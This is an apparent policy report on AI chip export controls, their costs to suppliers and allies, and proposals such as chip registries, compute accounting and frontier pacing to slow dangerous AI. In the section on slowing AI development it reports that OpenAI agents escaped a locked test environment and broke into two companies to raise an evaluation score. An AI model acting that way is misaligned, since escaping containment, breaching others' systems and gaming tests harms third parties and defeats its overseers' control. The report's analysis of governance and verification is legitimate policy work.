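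But the argument holds only if American chips take sales from Huawei, and Huawei already sells all it can make. Tom's Hardware reports that its output falls short of demand and that the price of the 950PR has risen about 20 percent. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* concludes that H200 exports would therefore add to China's compute rather than replace Chinese chips. More supply might lower Huawei's prices, and with them the profits it can spend on research, but the number of chips it sells would hardly change.

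In December 2025, TechInsights estimated Chinese demand for H200s at $40–50 billion, or about 1.3 to 1.7 million chips at $30,000 each. The initial American limit of 900,000 would have left Huawei at least 400,000 orders to compete for. According to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*, American officials considered options from a complete ban to flooding the market. The policy they chose allows enough chips to double China's domestic supply but too few to take Huawei's customers.

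Beijing can also protect Huawei's orders whatever Washington allows. Chinese officials told technology companies to reserve Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations, but the American licences required them to use the chips inside China. Tom's Hardware reports pressure to meet up to 80 percent of demand from domestic sources. The H200s stuck in Hong Kong are the clearest evidence, because Chinese companies wanted them and the United States had approved the sales. SemiAnalysis expects China to keep developing its own chips until it is self-sufficient, regardless of what the United States sells.

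The last step, keeping the power to cut China off, works poorly for chips that have already been delivered. IAPS notes that an H200 has no remote off switch, and that threatening to refuse future sales will not deter a buyer who has received hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Renting works much better, because Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia keep using CUDA, and the data centre can end their access immediately. A government that wants to keep China dependent on American chips should therefore prefer renting to selling, which is the reverse of American policy since November 2026. Renting has limits, however, because China restricts how much data its companies can send abroad.

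SemiAnalysis proposed as a compromise in 2025 that the United States allow better chips into China only once Chinese companies can ship competitive ones in large numbers. Huawei's 950PR has since surpassed the H20, and Huawei plans to make 750,000 of them this year. Under that rule, the United States could now license chips with a TPP of about 8,000, the level of the Ascend 950, which is below the present limit of 21,000.

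## Adding up the costs to suppliers, allies and bystanders

Blocking H200 sales to China costs Nvidia revenue, and most other controls also cost someone outside China money. Companies usually quote the sales they stand to lose. That figure differs from a control's total cost because allied companies win some of the lost business, suppliers sell some of the machines and chips to other buyers, and controls also harm some people who have nothing to do with AI.

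### A method for counting

Four entries cover most of the harm:

- **Sales lost.** What the restricted companies would have sold to the target without the control, minus what they sell to other customers instead.
- **Sales gained.** What allied rivals and the target's own companies sell in their place.
- **Ordinary goods.** Higher prices or shortages for buyers of things the control was not meant to restrict.
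- **Retaliation.** The damage the target could do in return, multiplied by how much more likely the control makes it.

Suppose a control stops an American toolmaker from selling $1 billion of machines to Chinese fabs. A Japanese company sells them $600 million of similar machines, and a Chinese company sells them the other $400 million. The United States has lost $1 billion of sales, but the United States and its allies together have lost only $400 million. The fabs still have all the machines they wanted, so the control has achieved nothing. When allies pick up most of the lost sales, the alliance loses little money because the control isn't keeping machines from the fabs.

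A fall in a company's share price already includes the profits that investors expect it to lose, so adding the two together counts the same loss twice. Stockpiling makes losses look smaller at first, because buyers who fear a ban make purchases early that the seller then misses in later years. Some published figures also come from scenarios that no government has adopted. ITIF (2025) models a complete separation of American chip companies from the Chinese market, and acknowledges that the real controls are much narrower.

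| Lever | Who loses sales | Who gains them | Effect on ordinary goods | Retaliation and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chipmaking equipment | Toolmakers in the countries that join | Toolmakers in countries that do not join, then Chinese ones | Large if the ban covers machines for older chips | Mineral controls; disputes with allies |
| Servicing of equipment | ASML, Tokyo Electron | Chinese parts and repair companies | Large, and sooner, if older fabs lose output | As for new equipment |
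| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which sell about $2.6 billion a year in China | Empyrean and other Chinese vendors | Delays for Chinese designers of simple chips | The 2025 ban ended in a bargain over rare earths |
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, server builders, foreign data centres | Huawei and other Chinese designers | Small, mostly gaming cards | Chinese limits on buying American chips |
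| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, very little during a shortage | CXMT | Almost none | Mineral controls |
| Training frameworks | Almost nobody, since the software is free | Huawei | Large if developers stop publishing | Legal challenges at home |
| Model weights | Developers that want to run models abroad | Open-weight developers | Small | Foreign governments build their own models |
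| Access to models | The developer | Rival developers, including Chinese ones | Total for customers during the worldwide shutdown of June 2026 | Foreign customers trust American services less |

Of the hardware controls, those on memory cost the least, because in a shortage Samsung can sell the stacks it cannot sell to China to other buyers. Controls on equipment have the widest range of costs, and economists have studied them most closely.

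### What the trade data show

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. It tracks them through four rounds of American controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. It leaves out the Entity List because customs data do not identify the buyer.

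For each controlled product, they compared the change in exports to China with the change in exports of the same product to other countries and the change in exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. This method, which economists call a triple difference, removes the effect of a worldwide boom in a product or a general fall in trade with China.

American chip exports to China fell by 22 percent in the main estimate, which is only weakly significant, and by 36 percent in an estimate that counts only months with some trade. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of 4 to 7 percent would have had the same effect, assuming that a 1 percent rise in price cuts exports by 5 percent. That tax looks small for a ban on the best AI chips because customs categories mix those chips with many that remained legal. Part of Nvidia's loss also probably appears in Taiwan's chip exports,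 which fell by 26 percent, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there.

American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly. Exports from the other six economies rose by 66 percent on average, or about $11.5 billion a year. The EU's rose by 139 percent, Singapore's by 94 percent and Japan's by 65 percent, while Taiwan's fell by 38 percent. The increase took about eight months to build up.

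This is good evidence that Chinese fabs bought far more from non-American toolmakers after the controls. It is weaker evidence that the controls caused all of the increase, for these reasons:

- China was subsidising new fabs at the same time. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in demand across broader groups of products, the estimated increase fell from 66 percent to 37 percent. In proportion, that is about $6.4 billion a year.
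- Chinese buyers were stockpiling ahead of the Dutch and Japanese rules, and the data end in August 2024, before that buying subsided.
- ASML says that it had "underserved" China before 2022 and was working through a backlog of orders, according to heise's *Lithography systems*.
- The customs categories do not separate an immersion scanner from a simpler machine, so the study cannot show how much of the equipment could make advanced chips.

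After the 2007 American rule on dual-use goods, affected Chinese firms' imports of the controlled products from all countries combined fell by 55 percent, according to the study by Liu and colleagues. Whether allies gain from a unilateral control depends on whether they make the same products, as they often do in chipmaking equipment.

### What happened to the suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS put a Chinese customer of an American company on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. Within twenty days, shares in the 156 affected suppliers were 2.5 percent lower than predicted from general market movements, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in all.

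The suppliers' accounts support the investors' judgement. Revenue, profits and employment fell compared with those of similar companies that exported to China but had no listed customers, and banks tightened lending to the suppliers. Investment in plant and equipment did not fall significantly. The suppliers also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed than similar companies did, perhaps because they feared that these customers would pass the goods on. In the three years after a listing, they did not find replacement customers in the United States, Europe or allied Asian countries. Suppliers outside the United States that served the same Chinese firms gained revenue. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's blog, reports that the listed firms also turned to suppliers inside China.

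The listings probably caused the fall in share prices, since the shares had not been falling in the ten days before. But the $130 billion is the total of one-off losses in market value over twelve years of listings, and it covers telecommunications and transport as well as chips. If investors valued these companies at twenty times their yearly profit, it corresponds to about $6.5 billion of lost profit a year. The figure may also include investors' fear of later controls. The study does not measure the effect of the chip rules since 2022, and chip suppliers have had many more alternative customers during the AI boom.

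### Are American toolmakers being designed out?

American toolmakers say that Chinese fabs are redesigning their production lines to avoid American machines, even ones that are legal to sell. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich of the think tank CSIS, argues that controls imposed only by the United States make its companies look unreliable, so the fabs choose Chinese, Japanese or European machines. The report adds that the American companies then have less revenue to spend on research and may lose their technical lead. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers, paid for the report.

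The usual reply, as it is to ASML's warning, is that China's push to replace foreign technology is older than the controls. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* also calls China's efforts to make its companies avoid American chips "long-standing". But before the controls, that push had achieved little in chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market then, because few customers wanted their machines. In 2025 they had 35 percent.

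The critics' claim about lost revenue is harder to establish. Many American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were still rising, but by much less than they would have without the redesigns. If the foreign share of the Chinese market falls from about 87 percent to 65 percent, foreign toolmakers still sell more as long as the market grows by over a third. Chinese imports of equipment nearly doubled in the year to December 2023. The smaller share will hurt foreign toolmakers much more if Chinese buying slows.

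The two kinds of replacement need different remedies. If a fab buys a Japanese machine instead of an American one, Japan could stop the loss by matching American controls. The MATCH Act aims at this problem. Matching controls would not help an American company that loses an order to Naura, and would probably send Naura more orders. Reinsch and colleagues recommend limiting further unilateral controls and offering allies incentives to join multilateral ones. That advice suits measurement tools better than etching and deposition tools, because Chinese machines are good at etching and deposition but not at measurement.

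### ASML's exposure

ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The company forecasts total sales of €44–45 billion (金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026)), so China should bring in about €9 billion.

The share has dropped quickly. China accounted for 47 percent of ASML's sales of new machines in the third quarter of 2024 and 42 percent a year later (ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*). Those percentages leave out servicing, so they are not directly comparable with the 20 percent. ASML (2025) warned investors that October that its Chinese sales would decline significantly in 2026. Still, much of the fall in the share comes from growth elsewhere, since ASML's sales to China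 were nearly $12 billion in 2024, not very far above this year's figure.

JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would leave ASML's revenue 10 percent lower than projected and its earnings per share about 12 percent lower (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). At this year's level of sales, that 10 percent is about €4.5 billion, half of ASML's sales in China. In JPMorgan's worst case, ASML would lose up to half its revenue from servicing immersion scanners in China, and Chinese demand for its less advanced equipment would fall by about a third. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a higher figure, with up to $9 billion of sales at risk, nearly all of ASML's sales in China.

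Both estimates may overstate the net loss for the next two years, because ASML could sell other customers some of the immersion scanners that China cannot buy. ASML cannot keep up with demand from AI (Euronews' *ASML posts record sales* (2026)). It had planned to raise its capacity for immersion scanners and standard EUV machines by about 30 percent in 2027, but 金融界 reports that this would still not be enough and that customers expect shortages until at least 2028. ASML could not replace the servicing revenue this way, because the machines it services are in China.

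Two ASML executives described Chinese competition differently on the same day in October. The finance chief, Roger Dassen, repeated the company's warning that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competition. The chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese lithography companies had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The statements are consistent if Chinese fabs avoid domestic scanners because they can still buy ASML's.

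*Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Dutch government is working with the European Commission, Germany and France against the bill and would consider EU countermeasures if it passed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that frequent changes in American policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their industries. Companies in those countries face this difficulty even when Washington is relaxing its rules.

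### Retaliation through minerals

China's main response has been to restrict minerals that it dominates. Several of its measures followed soon after a Western one.

| Date | Chinese measure | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Requires licences for exports of gallium and germanium | The Netherlands published its equipment controls |
| October 2023 | Restricts exports of graphite | The United States tightened its chip rules |
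| December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The United States restricted HBM, one day earlier |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | The United States announced worldwide tariffs |
| October 2025 | Adds five rare earths and covers some foreign goods made with Chinese ones | BIS issued its Affiliates Rule |

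China refines more than 90 percent of the world's graphite, a key material in electric car batteries, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. It has also used a purchasing ban and merger review. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying memory from Micron, and that August Intel abandoned a $5.4 billion takeover of the Israeli chipmaker Tower because Chinese regulators had not approved it.

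Losing access to some minerals would do far more damage than losing others. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, compared with an estimated cost of more than $600 billion for losing 30 percent of its neodymium. Rare earth shortages also did damage quickly. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it lacked rare earth magnets.

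Export controls should not be blamed for all of this. China imposed the April 2025 licences in response to tariffs, and it might have used its position in some later dispute anyway. The count should include only the risk that a control adds. If a new control raises the chance of the neodymium loss by one percentage point, its expected cost is $6 billion, more than JPMorgan's estimate of the sales ASML would lose in a year under the MATCH Act. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so an official has to make a judgement and write it down before choosing the control.

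Retaliation also weakens the country that uses it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alfaro and others, which found that China's 2010 cuts to its rare-earth export quotas led to new supply elsewhere and more innovation in industries that use rare earths. China suspended the October 2025 rules within weeks as part of the trade truce, but buyers now have one more reason to look for other sources.

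### Chips for cars and appliances

The controls so far have mostly spared older chips. These are cheap parts, usually 28-nanometre or older, that control things like engines, washing machines and factory equipment. China has about half of the world's capacity to make them, according to CSIS. But some buyers of gaming cards paid much more after the October 2023 chip rules, when Chinese online shops charged around $5,500 to $6,900 for Nvidia's RTX 4090, about three times Nvidia's price.

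A ban on all immersion scanners, or on every tool for 300-millimetre wafers, would affect far more people. Existing Chinese fabs would keep running, so any chip shortage would develop over years as demand grew and Chinese capacity did not. Adding a servicing ban could cut output much sooner. Companies elsewhere could build replacement fabs, but that would take years and require scanners from the same overstretched supplier.

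Foreign buyers have a lot at stake. China exported $256.75 billion of chips in the first eight months of 2026, Zhang reports, 104 percent more than a year earlier. The average price per chip rose 96 percent, so the number of chips rose only about 4 percent. With prices nearly doubled, the market has little slack to absorb a loss of supply. The export total includes advanced memory and chips that foreign companies make in China, so it overstates the trade in simple Chinese-made parts.

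The pandemic chip shortage gives an idea of the scale. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers lost production of 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue in 2021 because they couldn't get enough chips, many of them cheap. A dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia caused a smaller shortage in 2025. Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, and the Affiliates Rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. A day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, citing concerns about its chief executive's management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant, and within weeks Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico.

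Exempting the fabs that make ordinary chips would protect the supply of those chips, but SMIC obtained much of its equipment by ordering it for older fabs. Exempting only foreign-owned fabs in China, as the MATCH Act does, is safer, though most Chinese production of simple chips would still be exposed to the controls. A ban that still allowed servicing at fabs making only older chips would keep existing supply running while stopping new capacity. Inspectors would have to check what those fabs make, but the fabs already exist and inspectors would know how many machines they contain.

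## Using the same control points to slow dangerous AI development everywhere

Export controls do not limit what an American company does with American chips in an American data centre. Companies working under these conditions build the strongest models, and one of them was responsible for the most alarming incident of 2026. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. No export licence would have prevented this. Even the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was aimed at foreign military intelligence.

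A government that worries about dangerous models, whoever builds them, needs rules that also apply to its own companies. It could apply those rules where export controls already operate, at fabs, chips, data centres and models.

### Does a lead buy time?

Supporters of export controls often present them as a safety measure, because developers with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that strong chip controls and very strong security around model weights might let the US government control frontier development through domestic regulation alone, at least in the short term. Anthropic makes a similar case. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that advanced chips and the tools to make them are the most significant factor the United States can control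 in China's catching up. In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, democracies keep a commanding lead if they tighten compute controls now, and China's government comes close to the frontier if they do not.

This works only if the American lead is large enough to absorb the delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public models in early December, so a 90-day delay would use up nearly all of the lead if model quality were the right measure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is in compute. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute, which would let American developers recover lost ground quickly. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If four American developers held equal shares, each would have only about 2.25 times China's total.

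The leaders also have to use their lead to improve safety. A lead over China doesn't protect Anthropic from competition with OpenAI, and Axios describes the American laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that all of them slowed down but none wants to do it alone. There has been some voluntary slowing this year. The American compute advantage made it less risky but did not cause it, since the advantage was already several years old when the slowing began, after the July break-in.

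Critics of denying China chips think it intensifies the race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide one. Denial would make matters worse on balance only if it sped China up more than it slowed China down, or ruled out an agreement that was otherwise possible. The evidence that it speeds China up more is weak, because controls have increased Chinese research spending but China's compute is still a small fraction of America's. As for agreements, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Washington and Beijing set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents this autumn with the chip controls still in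 force.

The critics have a better case about the terms of any larger agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries. That strategy requires Washington to be willing to lift controls in return. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line" on export controls, which would leave Washington with much less to offer.

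Export controls make an agreement to slow dangerous AI development easier to check. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls concentrate compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

### Where a limit could bind everyone

A worldwide limit on dangerous AI development could start at the chip fabs. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) count only dozens of highly advanced fabs. They think governments could already spot the construction of a new fab, and could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that an existing one had shut down. ASML's delivery records for EUV machines would identify nearly all the highly advanced fabs, apart from those of SMIC and its partners.

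A cap on AI chips is harder to check than a shutdown of the fabs. AI chips used only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so a fab that has stopped making them looks much the same from outside as one that has not. Inspectors would have to go inside to see which designs the fab prints. Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of fab inspections as medium, meaning they still need significant effort.

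High-bandwidth memory would be easier to count, since nearly all of it goes into AI chips. But a chipmaker could avoid the count by using slower memory, like that in Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

Scher and Thiergart would keep a registry of chips rather than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. Governments would declare their chips, inspectors would count them, and cameras or remote location checks would then show whether any had left. Inspectors could begin the physical count at once if governments let them in. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave on-chip location tracking their lowest grade, given to methods with no working prototype, but Nvidia has since released a location tool.

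**Data-centre inspections.** Inspectors need to know what chips are doing as well as how many there are. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator logs every job and a verifier re-runs a sample of them in a data centre that both sides trust. The verifier then checks whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so its operator would have to account for at least two-thirds of them to rule out such a run. The verifier also has to add up the unexplained chip-hours across operators, because several operators could each leave too few for a forbidden run but enough between them.

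Inspectors could also restrict the links between chips. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that a model produces but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange in training. A 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run over 90 days needs about 250 times as many H100s as one group contains.

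Hidden sites are the main weakness of all these checks. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could spread a run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Seven such sites could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days.

A government can, without foreign cooperation, require its own developers to get a licence for any training run above a set amount of computation. Many of the tools exist, since BIS's rule of November 2026 already makes data centres measure how much compute their Chinese-owned tenants get. Applying the same measurement to American tenants would take a new law, because export law does not cover them.

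*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions two thresholds of the kind a regulator might use: a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which could complete the run in three days, but 3,250 H100s could complete it in 90. A regulator that watched only clusters above the first threshold would therefore miss many that could exceed the second.

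### What the designs would count

Two of the newest proposals do not restrict hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute among uses, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then limit the share that goes into making models more capable. Amodei proposes that a government agency block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety and security.

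| Design | What to count | Who counts it | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production moratorium (Barnett and colleagues) | Working advanced fabs | Rival states, from outside | Construction of a new fab, or power use at a closed one |
| Limit on training runs (Scher and Thiergart) | Chips, then chip-hours | International inspectors | Missing chips, or chip-hours that match no logged job |
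| "Compute Pause Button" (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Chips made and sold, and operations per run | Regulators, with sellers checking their buyers | Sales that do not match a global registry |
| Compute reallocation (Larsen and Dean) | Share of compute used for capabilities research | Independent auditors | Disclosures that do not match the records |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | Results of safety and capability tests | A government agency, with evaluators inside the company | Models or incidents that the company failed to report |

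The moratorium needs the least cooperation to verify, because a rival country can check compliance without entering any buildings. It is also the bluntest design, because shutting down a fab also stops it from making phone processors. The last two designs need people inside each company, which is feasible domestically but would be much harder to arrange between the United States and China. They also require more judgement than checking whether chips are in a building, because a developer could label an experiment as safety research when it also makes the model more capable.

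### Stopping new chips leaves the old ones running

Nvidia's output is roughly doubling every year, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to the 100 million or so that Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei implies for 2028. If owners retire a fifth of their chips each year, as in the earlier invented example, then

chips in use next year = 0.8 × chips in use this year + new chips.

If output had already been growing at this rate, about 37 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips would be in use at the end of 2026. The table shows the effects of four policies that start in January 2027. As in the invented example, an equipment ban takes two years to affect chip output.

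| Chips in use at year-end, in millions of H100-equivalents | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37 | 78 | 162 | 338 | 705 |
| No new chipmaking equipment for anyone | 37 | 78 | 162 | 230 | 284 |
| Chip output capped at the 2026 level | 37 | 53 | 65 | 75 | 83 |
| No new chips at all | 37 | 30 | 24 | 19 | 15 |

Under the equipment ban, the world would still have almost eight times as much compute in 2030 as it has now. The increase would probably be even larger, because chipmakers could make more AI chips on existing machines by making fewer phone processors. A ban that included the tools for making high-bandwidth memory would be harder to avoid.

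A complete halt would leave 15 million H100-equivalents running in 2030, enough for about 470 simultaneous runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The real number would be higher. Faults destroy well under 1 percent of chips a year at the supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, so most of the assumed losses come from owners replacing old chips with better ones, which they would stop doing if there were nothing better to buy.

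Better training methods weaken a hardware limit further. Suppose that each year they halve the compute needed for a given level of ability. In 2030, the 15 million remaining chips could do as much as 245 million chips using 2026 methods. Without a limit, the world would reach that level in the spring of 2028, so the halt would have delayed it by a little under three years. A halt would reduce effective compute only if methods improved by less than 25 percent a year.

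Barnett and colleagues suggest that a production moratorium might delay dangerous AI "by decades", even without rules on existing chips or research. The length of the delay depends on how much more compute dangerous AI needs. At the assumed rate of improvement, the halted stock of chips would provide ten times today's effective compute in under five years and a hundred times in just under ten. If dangerous AI needs a hundred times as much, a delay of two decades would require methods to improve by no more than about 57 percent a year.

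Recent evidence suggests that methods are improving faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) examines an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR and concludes that the company has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. Cotra finds it plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than the company having more compute. AI researchers also run on chips, so a fixed stock of chips would force developers to choose between running more AI researchers and running the experiments they propose. But a halt in chip production would not stop either activity.

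A rule about how companies use their chips applies immediately to the chips they already have. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, a company puts 64 percent of its compute into capabilities research. Their proposed cap of 15 percent would cut that by more than three quarters, equivalent to reversing about two years of growth in Nvidia's output. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't consider that enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

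### The pacing proposals of 2026

AI companies began asking for some of this machinery in June. OpenAI called for an international organisation able to coordinate a slowdown, a week after a similar statement from Anthropic, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports. On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends building the tools first, because governments that wait until they need them may be unable to coordinate, or may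 have to use much worse ones.

In early September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further. In a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) site, they called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves. But agreements between competitors can break competition law, and some of the most important coordination needs government support, as Amodei (2026) acknowledged later that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are good enough for researchers to learn from. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

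Amodei's November essay turned this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026) explains in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that a government agency could block an internal training run as well as a release, which comes close to requiring a licence to train. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute companies may use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. Al Ramiah and colleagues instead chose compute because tests cannot find dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a regulator can count operations before a model exists.

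The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed a training run, and Parekh says the delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on capability and disclosed that the company had paused training its most capable models in September. Their essay, unlike Amodei's, proposed no government role, waiting period or enforcement.

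Amodei's plan uses different control points for China and the United States. For China, he wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). At home, he would regulate models and training. The Chip Security Act's location checks apply only to exported chips, so they would not cover chips in the United States. If China later agreed to a joint limit, its inspectors would need a registry of those chips, which none of the three bills creates.

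Critics attack the plan from several directions:

- Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He compares it with driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Supposing, as he does, that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the dangerous level, 14 days each adds up to 12 weeks. The proposed legal wait would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the extra year that Amodei wants.
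- Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom but does not want the industry to police itself. Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay. This objection has less force against the November plan, which gives the power to an agency.
- David Sacks, the former White House adviser, treated the September alarm as a political ploy. He suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, which set it off, had been "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

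The plan's prospects in Congress are uncertain. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects more interest once Democrats take control of both houses in January, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot teach

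Al Ramiah and colleagues offer the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a model. It combines restrictions on equipment with inspections of material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, suppliers may sell specialised nuclear equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect the material that the equipment handles. Suppliers keep common lists of this equipment. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, much as a verifier would compare a data centre's logs with its chips.

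Nuclear inspections and export controls have each caught things that the other would miss. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a few dozen grams of plutonium, and IAEA samples showed that it had done so more often than it admitted. Iraq hid an enrichment programme from inspectors, who visited only the sites it had declared and learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, supplier governments agreed to control equipment with both civil and nuclear uses, and from 1997 the IAEA could ask countries for wider access, including to undeclared sites. An AI regime would need the same combination, with inspectors using sales records for lithography machines and memory to find fabs and data centres that nobody had declared.

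The comparison with plutonium has limits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount has not shrunk, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as training methods improve. Plutonium also stays where inspectors can measure it, while a trained model is a file that its owner can copy abroad in under an hour, so inspectors have to detect the training run while it is happening.

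The treaty also does not oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to accept inspections. An AI treaty modelled on it would exempt the country with the most advanced developers, as export controls already do. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, because they bound the two leading nuclear powers. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, and for up to thirteen years each side could check what left the other's factory. Inspectors could similarly count the memory stacks leaving a plant without seeing how the plant makes them.
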